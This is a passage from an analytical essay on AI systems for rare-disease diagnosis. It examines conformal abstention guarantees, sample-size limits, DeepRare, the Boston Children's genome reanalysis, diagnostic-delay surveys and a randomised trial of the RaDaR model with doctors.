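Even the overall promise assumes that the right answer is among the labels in the data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this assumption, coverage can fall short of its target by as much as the chance that the next case has a new label. The paper estimates that chance with a variant of Turing's rule, which uses the number of items seen exactly once. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 diagnosed patients, and 150 of them have a disease that no one else in the group has. The chance that the next patient's disease is new is about 151/1,001, or 15%. A list that contains only diseases already in the data can be right at most about 85% of the time, whatever the cut-off.

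The proposed remedy is to add a "joker" to the list, an entry that stands for every label not in the data. The program includes the joker unless the evidence suggests that the label is already in the data. On simulated data and photographs of celebrities, this kept coverage near its target where the standard method fell below it. The joker warns a doctor that the disease may be missing from the list, while softmax and LIRICAL give no such warning.

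The promised error rate is still an average over all cases. When unseen labels were very rare in the simulation, the estimated chance of one was so small that no list included the joker, and the lists missed every case with an unseen label. Overall coverage hardly changed because there were so few such cases. The same could happen in a family practice, where almost everyone has a common condition.

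### Certifying the endorsed answers

A doctor who wants one diagnosis instead of a list needs a promise about the answers that the program endorses, for example that at least 80% of them are right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, derive a guarantee of this kind. For a large calibration set, it is roughly

promised accuracy = share of right answers kept × overall accuracy / share of cases answered

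A program that keeps every right answer reaches the accuracy ceiling, for example 46% for Llama-3.1-8B when it answers 10% of ultra-rare patients.

Jiang and colleagues' matching program was right 81.0% of the time when it endorsed answers only for the tenth of ultra-rare patients with the largest margins between its top two candidates. That figure describes past cases, so they calculated how many solved cases they would need to promise an error rate on future ones, allowing a 10% risk that an unlucky sample would certify a threshold that did not meet that rate.

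| Promised accuracy | Gap below 81.0% | Answered cases needed | Patients needed if the program answers 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 points | about 20 | about 200 |
| 70% | 11 points | about 50 | about 500 |
| 80% | 1 point | about 2,660 | about 26,600 |

The number explodes because the sample has to show that the true accuracy is above the promise and did not just look that way by luck. If 81 of 100 endorsed answers are right, the true rate could easily be 78%. For an accuracy a and a promise τ, a standard approximation for the number of answered cases is

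n ≈ 1.64 × τ(1 − τ) / (a − τ)²

Halving the gap between a and τ quadruples the number of cases needed. With a = 0.81 and τ = 0.80, the formula gives 1.64 × 0.16 / 0.0001, or about 2,600 cases. For the 70% promise it gives only about 30, but the formula is too optimistic for small samples. No number of cases could support a promise of 81% or more.

The whole collection has 4,780 ultra-rare patients, so answering for a tenth of them gives 478 cases. With one cut-off for all patients, as a clinic would need, the program's accuracy was only 71.0%. At that accuracy, no sample would be large enough to support a promise of 80%, and by the same formula a promise of 70% would take about 3,400 answered cases.

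### Patients with the same disease

The calculation also assumes that each patient is independent evidence, but patients with the same disease are not, because the program compares all of them with the same profile. If it recognises the disease in one patient, it will probably recognise it in the next.

Jiang and colleagues measured this on the 939 ultra-rare patients in their sample, who had 207 diseases between them, or about 4.5 patients each. The correlation between the results of two patients with the same disease was 0.553, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean that the program always got both right or both wrong. The usual correction divides the sample by

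1 + (patients per disease − 1) × correlation

which is 1 + 3.5 × 0.553, or about 2.9. The 939 patients therefore count for only about 322 independent ones, and a second estimate puts the number at 268. If the same correction applied to the 94 patients in the answered tenth of this sample, they would count for about 32, which is too few for a promise of 70%.

In the full collection, the program gave answers for 478 patients, who had 94 diseases among them. Its accuracy was 81.0% when each patient counted equally and 64.6% when each disease did. A hospital whose future patients have a different mix of diseases might see accuracy closer to the lower figure.

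### Holding out whole diseases

A hospital will regularly see patients with diseases that were absent from its calibration data. To imitate this, Jiang and colleagues split their cases so that all patients with a given disease were on the same side of the split. They set the threshold on one side and checked it on the other, using a method that already allowed for the similarity between patients with the same disease. The error rate exceeded the promised rate in 11–44% of these splits, compared with 13–23% of random splits, in which a disease could appear on both sides.

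Some of these failures are probably chance, because the error rate on a small test group can exceed the promised rate even when the threshold is sound. The two ranges also overlap at the lower end, so the promised rate sometimes holds for a new disease. But a method that fails in up to 44% of trials offers little protection, and a hospital cannot tell from the promised rate whether it will hold. A margin that reliably identifies correct answers for diseases with detailed profiles may be much less reliable for a disease with a thin profile.

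### Pooling related diseases

Hospitals could set one cut-off for a group of related diseases, such as inherited disorders of metabolism. Nine calibration patients would then be enough for the whole group. This assumes the program does about equally well on every disease in it. In the RAMEDIS test set, a shared cut-off would mostly reflect phenylketonuria, which has far more patients there than any other disease. Other programs group diseases by how their scores are distributed, but they need several patients with a disease to assign it to a group. According to Ding and colleagues, the rarest classes usually get the ordinary shared cut-off.

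In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) promise coverage averaged over diseases or groups instead of patients, so a group with five patients counts as much as one with 500. This stops common diseases from dominating the average, but a disease can still have 20% coverage if others have 95%. The lists also have to include every disease if the groups without calibration patients have more total weight than the permitted error rate. With equal weight for each of the 8,553 diseases in the matching program, the missing ones would have 91% of the weight, far above the 10% that a 90% promise allows. The method lets a hospital reduce the weight of missing groups after it sees which ones they are, but those diseases then count for less in the promise.

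### Pooling patients across countries

International registries could supply more patients, but those patients would need to cover more diseases. Under the correction above, 207 diseases are equivalent to at most 207 / 0.553, or about 374, independent cases, however many patients the registries enrol. At the same correlation, the 2,660 independent answered cases needed for an 80% promise would require at least 1,470 diseases.

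Promising a separate error rate for each disease would soon require more patients than are available. The diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues knew only from published reports had about 31 reported cases or families each. Calibration would need nine patients and checking the result another 35, which is already more than that and leaves none for writing the disease's profile or training a model.

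Pooling registries also requires assuming that a new hospital's patients resemble those in the registries. But the accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' program ranged from 0% to 53.8% across three outside collections. A hospital that adopts the program is in effect a fourth collection, so the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals. By the same ranking argument, promising with 90% confidence that the next hospital will do no worse than the lowest so far requires at least nine hospitals. Three hospitals give only 75% confidence, and the lowest accuracy among the three collections is 0%.

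A hospital can avoid this assumption by calibrating on its own patients. But even the 70% promise would require about 500 people with confirmed ultra-rare diseases, assuming the program's best accuracy and independent patients.

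## DeepRare and the Boston Children's reanalysis: looking up evidence and having experts check it

A doctor who has never seen a disease can recognise it from a good written description, and a program that searches the literature might do the same. This is the strongest reply to the worry that some diseases are missing from a system's data, because a single published description could be enough. A search can also find diseases described after a model's training text was collected. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year.

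Looking up a disease doesn't calibrate a system's confidence in the result. But that confidence matters less if experts check every suggestion before anyone acts on it, as they did in a 2026 study at Boston Children's Hospital.

### How DeepRare works

Zhao and colleagues built DeepRare, a system that searches for evidence before it ranks diseases. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, with tests covering 2,919 diseases. A central language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, directs more than 40 tools and stores what they return.

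If a doctor enters free text, DeepRare first converts it into HPO terms. It then searches the web, PubMed, Orphanet and OMIM, and looks for similar patients among 67,795 earlier cases, most from published reports. Two older diagnostic programs and a language model working without references each suggest five diseases. The central model combines all this into a tentative list. If the patient's DNA sequence is available, Exomiser ranks the genetic variants and the model revises the list.

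DeepRare next looks up each disease on the list and judges whether it fits the patient. If it rules out every disease, it searches more widely and starts again. It then outputs a ranked list of five diseases, each with a short argument and numbered references. A last check removes links that do not open.

### How much looking things up helps

Given only patients' findings, DeepRare had an average Recall@1 of 57.2% on seven public test sets, compared with 33.4% for the best language model working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. That average weights the sets equally, although they range from 40 to 2,283 patients. Weighting patients equally gives about 44% for DeepRare. Its Recall@1 ranged from 29.2% on discharge notes from a Boston hospital to 72.6% on RAMEDIS, the metabolic disease registry.

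Zhao and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. The first four rows below use GPT-4o as the central model, and the last uses DeepSeek-V3.

| Patients | Model alone | With similar-case search only | With other tools and self-check only | Full DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS (624) | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| MME (40) | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| LIRICAL (370) | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
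| HMS (88) | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Xinhua Hospital, diseases absent from the case bank (153) | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

On RAMEDIS, almost all the gain came from finding similar earlier patients. Zhao and colleagues explain that the case bank holds cases much like those in RAMEDIS and MME. These results show that DeepRare can recognise another patient with a disease already in its case bank, but not that it can diagnose a disease missing from the bank.

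Some of the gain may also come from leakage. Zhao and colleagues removed cases from the bank that were identical to a test case, but this would not remove a second record of the same patient with slightly different findings. The MME and LIRICAL patients come from published papers, so a literature search could also return the paper that describes the test patient.

The last row is the most direct test of the reply. Of 153 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai whose diseases were absent from the case bank, the language model alone was right for 40 (26.1%) and DeepRare for 57 (37.3%). Looking up evidence helped, as it had in one of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues pooled. But DeepRare was right for 58.3% of all 975 test patients at the hospital, so diseases missing from the bank were still much harder to diagnose.

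A DeepSeek model with internet access averaged 27.5% on the seven public sets, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 without it (27.1%). DeepRare's advantage must therefore come from its sources other than web search, such as the case bank, or from how it combines its sources.

Adding exome data, which cover the protein-coding parts of the genome, raised DeepRare's Recall@1 from 39.9% to 69.1% for 168 Xinhua patients. Exomiser scored 55.9% on the same patients. On 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan, DeepRare scored 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%. DeepRare receives Exomiser's ranking as an input, so the language model and its searches added about 22 correct answers in the first group and 9 in the second.

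### What the 95.4% measures

Zhao and colleagues report 95.4% expert agreement with DeepRare's reasoning, meaning the average share of its references that specialists judged both reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis it had reached. Ten specialists reviewed 180 cases, with three specialists on each. The figure does not measure how many diagnoses were right.

If DeepRare's first diagnosis was right in 57% of the 180 cases, and every reference in those cases was good, then reference accuracy in the other cases must have averaged (0.954 − 0.57) / 0.43, or about 89%, for overall reference accuracy to reach 95.4%. A doctor who checked the references would have found most of them sound even when the diagnosis was wrong.

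DeepRare's failures are consistent with this. Three specialists examined 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from its list of five. Only five involved a factual error in the reasoning, and another five involved misuse of a source. In 82 cases, DeepRare gave the findings the wrong weight, for example by relying on a common antibody result and neglecting a much more informative low enzyme level. In 77, it named a disease that looks like the right one, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome for a disorder of the gene CTCF. In the remaining 31, it named a related disease.

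References do little to prevent such errors because they usually support only one half of a likelihood ratio. A paper can establish that a disease causes seizures, but to judge how strongly seizures point to that disease, a doctor also needs to know how often other diseases cause them. DeepRare's final instructions tell the model to explain why each of the five diseases fits the patient. The doctor therefore receives an argument for each one, although usually at most one of the diseases is correct.

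Errors can also occur before the search begins. When physicians checked the findings that DeepRare had extracted from 366 free-text records, they judged 13.1% of the results incorrect. In one case, the program inferred sepsis from a mention of autoinflammatory syndrome, a mistake that good references for sepsis would not have revealed.

### Why DeepRare always gives an answer

DeepRare ranks candidate diseases but doesn't assign them probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues measure its accuracy but not its calibration. It also cannot abstain, because it repeats its search until at least one disease passes the system's own check.

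This is especially a problem when the right disease is not written up anywhere. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 10% of wrong diagnoses, and each round proposes five. The chance that at least one wrong diagnosis survives is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, in the first round. If the rounds were independent, the chance would reach 93% by the fifth round. The repeated rejections were evidence that nothing fits, but the doctor sees only the final list. A hospital could record how many rounds each case took and test whether diagnoses from later rounds are wrong more often. If they are, the system could use the number of rounds to decide when to abstain.

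The instructions also require every diagnosis to be a rare disease, so a patient with a common condition is given five rare diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues offer an optional first step that separates rare from common diseases. In a test group where 20% of people had a rare disease, 84% of the people it labelled as having one actually had one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to about 56% in a population where 1 person in 17 has a rare disease.

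### Reanalysing 376 unsolved cases

The Boston study used a language model to suggest leads and left the diagnosis to specialists. *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech and colleagues, NEJM AI, June 2026) reanalysed 376 cases that specialists had already analysed without finding a cause. The study used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a reasoning model that searches the web and cites its sources.

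Such cases are worth revisiting because knowledge about the genome keeps growing. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's centre for rare disease research, says in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that a patient's data may list 500,000 genetic differences, with up to 10,000 left after filtering. For each patient, the researchers gave the model the filtered table, the patient's HPO terms, basic details such as age and, in some cases, a doctor's notes. They asked it for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it. The model took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

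The researchers first tried the model on 20 solved cases, and it got 19 right. When they rechecked the other case, they found that the model had named two genetic causes where they had found only one. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) also describes larger tests. The model found the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 varied cases, and gave the right diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In 15 cases with a newer kind of sequencing, it named the right gene every time and both faulty copies in 12. These results probably overstate how well it would do on new patients, because the researchers used the cases to improve their instructions to the model and every solved case had an answer that specialists could find.

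For the unsolved cases, at least two team members reviewed each candidate using the criteria that clinical laboratories apply to genetic variants. A result counted as a diagnosis only if the experts classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team told the family.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
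| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% (4.9–17.6%) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% (1.8–16.0%) |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% (0.1–3.6%) |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% (1.7–40.5%) |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% (2.9–7.5%) |

Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, which someone outside the research team had already made but which were missing from the team's records. The other 11 were new, or 2.9% of the cases. The rediscoveries are still useful evidence because they were an unplanned test in which the model reached answers that others had confirmed. The number of outside diagnoses the model missed is unknown.

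Looking up evidence seems to have worked for some very rare diseases. One patient, Kyra, had waited nearly 20 years for an explanation of her muscle weakness. The model pointed to the gene HSPB8, and doctors diagnosed a form of myofibrillar myopathy. A charity cited by ABC News puts the number of published cases at about 60. In another case, the model inferred from a run of poor-quality readings that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the table did not list the deletion. Further sequencing confirmed it.

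The model's contribution to the yield is harder to determine, because some of the variants were already listed as pathogenic in public databases and a routine search might have found them. Jaech and colleagues call for trials that compare the method with other approaches.

### The other 358 cases

OpenAI does not fully describe what the model suggested in the 358 cases that remained unsolved, or say how many leads the experts rejected. It says the researchers did not measure the workload from false leads.

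Beggs says that the model usually nominates two to six genetic changes per case and that "maybe none is the right answer". At that rate, 376 cases would produce about 750 to 2,250 leads. Assuming one confirmed lead for each of the 18 diagnoses, roughly 0.8% to 2.4% of leads proved right. Counting only one lead per case gives 4.8%. Some of the other leads may also be right but lack the evidence to prove it. Researchers are now studying one of them further, a possible link between the gene S1PR1 and the skin condition vitiligo.

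The model also gave confidence scores. On solved cases, these averaged 85.6 when the model was right in both runs and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. It's not known whether the scores also separated good leads from bad in the unsolved cases, and OpenAI warns that they are not calibrated probabilities.

Even if the scores had been calibrated on solved cases, they would have been far too high on unsolved ones. In the two larger trials, the model was right in both runs for 93 of 108 cases (odds of 6.2 to 1). Among the unsolved cases, the odds of a confirmed diagnosis were 18 to 358, or about 0.05 to 1. The base-rate correction used for RareAlert would turn a score of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) into odds of 19 × 0.05 / 6.2, or about 0.15 to 1, which is a probability of 13%. The real figure could differ because unsolved patients are also unlike solved ones in other ways. Some have diseases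 with no single genetic cause, or with kinds of genetic change that the study did not systematically examine.

The 18 diagnoses cannot show how good the scores are, because the reviewers used the scores to concentrate on the most promising leads. A correct lead with a low score was therefore less likely to be confirmed. The final laboratory test doesn't remove this bias, because it only confirms that the patient has the variant, and experts still judge whether the variant causes the symptoms. To test the scores, a future study would need reviewers who assess the leads without seeing the scores.

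Reports of results also tend to omit or misstate the number of cases searched. ABC News reported that the researchers used data from 18 patients, when they had used data from 376. The results at the top of OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), a page for business customers, include more than 40 diagnoses but not the number of cases searched.

### What a wrong lead costs

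In Boston, wrong leads took up experts' time, but families did not receive false diagnoses from the leads that experts rejected. Catherine Brownstein, who co-authored the study, says that analysts can spend several hours on a variant before ruling it out. If two reviewers each needed one hour per lead with the model's evidence already in hand, checking 750 to 2,250 leads would take 1,500 to 4,500 hours, or about 80 to 250 hours per diagnosis. The confidence scores may have reduced that time by showing reviewers where to start.

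Better tools for looking up evidence could reduce the time further. In a test with rare-disease analysts, *Evidence Aggregator*, a Microsoft tool that finds and summarises papers on genetic variants, cut review time by 34%. It extracted details about individual cases and variants with about 80% accuracy, so analysts still have to check these details against the papers.

How likely a lead must be before it is worth following depends on what a mistake costs. If a right lead brings a benefit B and a wrong one costs C, following a lead with probability p is worthwhile on average when

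p > C / (B + C)

If the effort of checking a wrong lead is a hundredth of the value of a diagnosis, a lead is worth checking when its chance of being right is above about 1%, so leads that are right 1–5% of the time can justify the work. If acting on a wrong lead does half as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the threshold is 33%, and the same leads fall far below it.

Stav Rones, who took part in research at the Boston centre, says one of the biggest benefits of his diagnosis was knowing what it meant for having children. A wrong genetic diagnosis would mislead a family about that decision, and could also lead to unsuitable treatment or stop the search for the real cause. Zhao and colleagues designed DeepRare's web application for patients as well as clinicians. Patients can enter symptoms and receive a list of diseases with references, but those who act on a suggested diagnosis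 directly have no probability to compare with the threshold for acting on it.

For a family doctor, the harm from a wrong lead depends on what the doctor does next. If the doctor refers the patient to a genetics clinic, experts check the lead, so a mistake mostly means an unnecessary appointment and perhaps a test. Starting treatment or telling the family that they have an answer skips that check. The doctor may also be unable to spot the error, since few family doctors have seen the diseases on the list. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher quoted by Spichak, suspects that AI errors are harder to detect in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer.

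Keeping these tools from patients also has a downside, since many never reach a centre like the one in Boston. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* mentions a family who reportedly used ChatGPT and clinical data from their doctors to identify a congenital neurological disease after a long misdiagnosis. But a family whose lead was wrong is much less likely to make the news, so such stories don't show how often this works.

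## Doctors on rare diseases, alone and with AI advice

The specialists in the Boston study could reject a wrong lead because they knew how to judge a genetic variant. Most people with a rare disease first see a doctor who may never have seen a case of it and would have to weigh an AI's advice without that knowledge. Whether the advice helps depends partly on how well these doctors diagnose rare diseases on their own.

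### How long a diagnosis takes

*Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of patients and their families, conducted for EURORDIS, a European alliance of rare-disease patient organisations. The results cover 6,507 people in 41 countries with nearly 1,700 diseases. The average time from first symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years.

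Few patients waited close to the average of 4.7 years. Half had a diagnosis within about nine months, while a quarter waited five years or more, and the longest waits raised the average. Most of the delay came after patients first sought care. On average, they saw a health professional about five months after symptoms began and got a diagnosis 4.3 years later.

Age made the largest difference. People whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 had 4.7 times the odds of a longer wait, compared with people whose symptoms began at 50 or later. Those who had received a wrong diagnosis had 2.4 times the odds. Misdiagnosis affected 73% of respondents, but the survey's broad definition included cases where doctors dismissed the symptoms or called them psychological. Patients who saw eight or more professionals had about five times the odds of a longer wait, though this is partly circular,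 since a longer search involves more doctors. Women waited longer than men. Patients in northern and western Europe waited longer than those in the rest of the continent, perhaps because patients in less well-funded health systems get a diagnosis quickly or not at all.

Faye and colleagues found no significant difference between diseases above and below 1 case per 100,000 people, the threshold below which language models' accuracy collapsed in tests by Jiang and colleagues. This doesn't show that doctors handle both groups equally well, because the survey includes only people who eventually got a diagnosis, and patients with the rarest diseases may be the least likely to get one.

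A long wait for a referral may delay diagnosis more than a disease's rarity does. *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases*, a study of 1,216 people in a Spanish patient registry, defines a delay as a wait of more than a year for a diagnosis. It attributes about 30% of delays to waits of over six months between the first visit and referral to a specialist. If that link is causal, a tool that helps family doctors decide whom to refer could shorten the search even if it never names the disease.

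The survey relied on respondents' memories for dates, and 12% of them had been diagnosed before 2000. Respondents also volunteered to take part, and people who had been through a long and painful search for a diagnosis may have been more willing to answer. About a quarter of all responses, counting those from outside Europe, came from EURORDIS's own panel, 21% of whose members replied. The rest came through patient organisations, social media and Facebook advertisements. Faye and colleagues say they cannot estimate the bias.

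### Why the averages differ

Other published averages range from 3.4 years, in *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, to the five to eight years that Ho and colleagues give. Much of this spread comes from the small group of patients with very long waits. In Campania, in southern Italy, 46% of 7,909 patients waited more than a year, close to the 48% in the European survey. The two averages still differ by more than a year because a few waits of several decades can raise an average without changing the share of patients who wait over a year. That share is therefore the better figure to compare. It also fits the International Rare Diseases Research Consortium's goal, cited in *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases* (Benito-Lozano, López-Villalba and colleagues, 2022), that doctors should be able to diagnose a known rare disease within a year.

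Studies also differ in which patients they count and when they stop measuring the wait. A group of 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals waited 3.8 years on average for a doctor to first suspect the disease, which is earlier than a confirmed diagnosis. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues cite a UK average of 5.6 years and an estimate that half of patients with rare diseases there never get a diagnosis. Averages leave out these undiagnosed patients because their waits have no end date.

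For the same reason, better diagnosis can lengthen the average wait for a diagnosis. When a new genetic test solves a 20-year-old case, it adds a 20-year wait to the average. In the European survey, people diagnosed before 2000 had waited 2.5 years on average, compared with 5.2 years for those diagnosed between 2020 and 2022. If a hospital adopted an AI advisor and its average rose, it could not tell from that figure whether the advisor had failed or had solved old cases.

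### How well doctors judge their own certainty

A doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, so a missed diagnosis does less harm if doctors become less confident when they are less accurate. In a 2013 experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their confidence averaged 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

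If a rating of 6.4 means 64%, these doctors overrated their chance of being right on the hard cases by about 58 percentage points. The pattern resembles that of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose stated confidence also barely fell on ultra-rare diseases. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. The doctors asked for reference material more often on the harder cases, though, so they had some sense of the difficulty.

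A later review of 77 studies also found that clinicians' confidence was poorly calibrated, whatever their experience. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment with hospital doctors in training, reports almost no relation between doctors' average accuracy and their average confidence (R² = 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect relation). This compares doctors with one another, so individual doctors may still have been more confident on the cases they got right. The trainees found the cases they got wrong more complex and put more effort into them. But they wanted to consult extra resources on 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

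The 2013 experiment sorted its cases by difficulty, not rarity, and had only two cases of each kind. But a hard case is much like a rare disease in that doctors reach a plausible answer without knowing about a better one, so nothing in their own reasoning would lead them to doubt it.

### What happens when the AI is wrong or abstains

Engineers who test abstention on past cases usually assume that a doctor who gets no answer from the AI decides as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians in nine American states, about three-quarters of them doctors and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

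Each clinician read nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are common causes of this condition, and a patient may have any combination of them or none. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments. They did the first three cases alone. For the other six, an AI model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each cause.

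The researchers selected 28 of the model's 135 predictions. Only 10% of those 28 were right. One group of clinicians saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead, next to the model's scores for other possible causes of the patient's condition. Because the researchers already knew the answers, the model abstained almost exactly when it should have, which no real system could do. The results below cover only those 28 predictions.

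| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether the patient had the disease | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Disease present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Disease absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct on whether to treat | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

An earlier analysis of the same experiment put diagnostic accuracy at 66%, 56% and 64%, with the same pattern.

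Wrong AI predictions clearly harmed clinicians' decisions, and having the AI abstain instead removed most of the harm to diagnoses. When the AI abstained, though, clinicians were less likely to diagnose the disease than when they worked alone, whether or not the patient had it. Diagnostic accuracy barely changed because fewer false diagnoses offset more missed ones. But clinicians withheld treatment from 42% of the patients who needed it, as often as when the AI had misled them, and gave unneeded treatment about as often as they had alone.

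The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not. Every clinician did the unassisted cases first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the change from unassisted decisions. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

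Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Clinicians may have taken silence about pneumonia to mean that the AI had found no pneumonia. A few minutes earlier, they had all passed a check confirming that the AI "may or may not" believe the patient had the condition, so if this is the reason, a correct explanation in advance did not prevent the mistake. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia can attribute the breathlessness to heart failure. In an earlier experiment, where people looked for animals in photographs and saw either the AI's whole prediction or nothing, abstaining did protect them from its errors. Finally, clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 when they worked alone), and slower, more deliberate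 reasoning may lead to more mistakes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

A wrong prediction lowered diagnostic accuracy by 23 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by six among doctors, who have more training, although Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to test the difference. An experienced family doctor diagnosing an ultra-rare disease may be as easily misled as the less trained clinicians.

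Explanations do not seem to solve this. In a 2023 trial by the same team, clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own and 61.7% of the time after seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The University of Michigan, where the team works, reports that clinicians failed to catch the bad advice even when the AI explained its reasoning. DeepRare's references pose a similar problem because most are sound even when the diagnosis is wrong.

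### The RaDaR trial

The experiments with respiratory failure involved diseases that every hospital doctor knows. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* describes a randomised trial of RaDaR, a language model for rare diseases. RaDaR has 32 billion parameters, which makes it small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Its developers trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 artificial ones, which a language model wrote from Orphanet's disease profiles. The published cases covered only 3.5% of diseases with fewer than one case per million people, and the artificial ones raised that to 33%. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are still missing from the training data because nobody has recorded their findings in a usable form.

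The developers recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals through social media in January 2026, and 76 finished the trial. They worked in neurology, internal medicine or paediatrics and had a median of four years' experience. Each diagnosed five patients with rare diseases in their own field. The cases came from the records of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, cut off before the diagnosis or the decisive test. The doctors first answered from their own knowledge, then tried again with either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR.

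Doctors were right in about 12% of cases without help, 28.0% with the internet, and 49.4% with both the internet and RaDaR. Adding RaDaR to the internet raised accuracy by 21.4 points (confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), and the doctors took no longer over each case. This is good evidence that a model can help doctors who know little about a disease. The trial doesn't show whether RaDaR beats an ordinary chatbot, because the comparison group wasn't allowed to use one. The scoring was also generous, since a closely related disease counted as correct.

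After each case, doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 65.9% of the wrong diagnoses in the RaDaR group, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. Combining these percentages with the accuracy figures gives the following counts.

| Diagnosis | Internet only (200 cases) | Internet and RaDaR (180 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 (28%) | 89 (49%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |
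| Wrong, with lower confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |

Doctors using RaDaR made fewer errors overall but a larger number of confident ones. Doctors who used only the internet were unsure in 73% of the cases they got wrong, so they had a reason to keep looking. Doctors with RaDaR were unsure in only 34% of the cases they got wrong.

Doctors' confident diagnoses were not noticeably less reliable with RaDaR. Even if every right diagnosis had been made with high confidence, only 59% of highly confident diagnoses would have been right in the internet group and 60% in the RaDaR group. Doctors in both groups overrated their confident answers, and RaDaR made them confident much more often.

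The developers' own summary figure for calibration is harder to interpret. They took the gap between each doctor's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the result, counted as 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The average gap was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without. But this measure can rise without any loss of calibration. A doctor who is right 49% of the time and always says 49% is perfectly calibrated, yet the average gap is

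0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.50

For a doctor who is right 28% of the time and always states 28% confidence, it is 0.40. The gain in accuracy could therefore explain the whole difference, so the counts of confident errors are better evidence.

The developers did not report separate results for the cases RaDaR got wrong, so it is unclear how many of the 60 confident errors came from following its advice. RaDaR's list of five diseases included the right one for 67% of 211 other records from the same hospital. If the trial cases were similar, the list lacked the right disease for about a third of them. Doctors also seem to have passed over some correct suggestions, since they were right in only 49% of cases.

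Confident errors in the trial harmed no one. In a hospital, a doctor who was sure of a rare disease would usually order a test for it, and a negative result would correct many of these errors. Misplaced confidence does the most harm when no decisive test exists, or when the doctor treats the patient or stops looking for other diagnoses without testing.

RaDaR's developers also estimated how much time it could save. They gave it the records of the 113 Beijing patients visit by visit and let it suggest up to ten diseases each time. In 61% of cases, it listed the right disease before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it, and the average lead was 1.9 months. These patients had waited 40 months before reaching the two hospitals, so the gain was about 4% of their total wait. A family doctor using a model earlier could save more time, but the records would be thinner and there would be far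 more patients without a rare disease.

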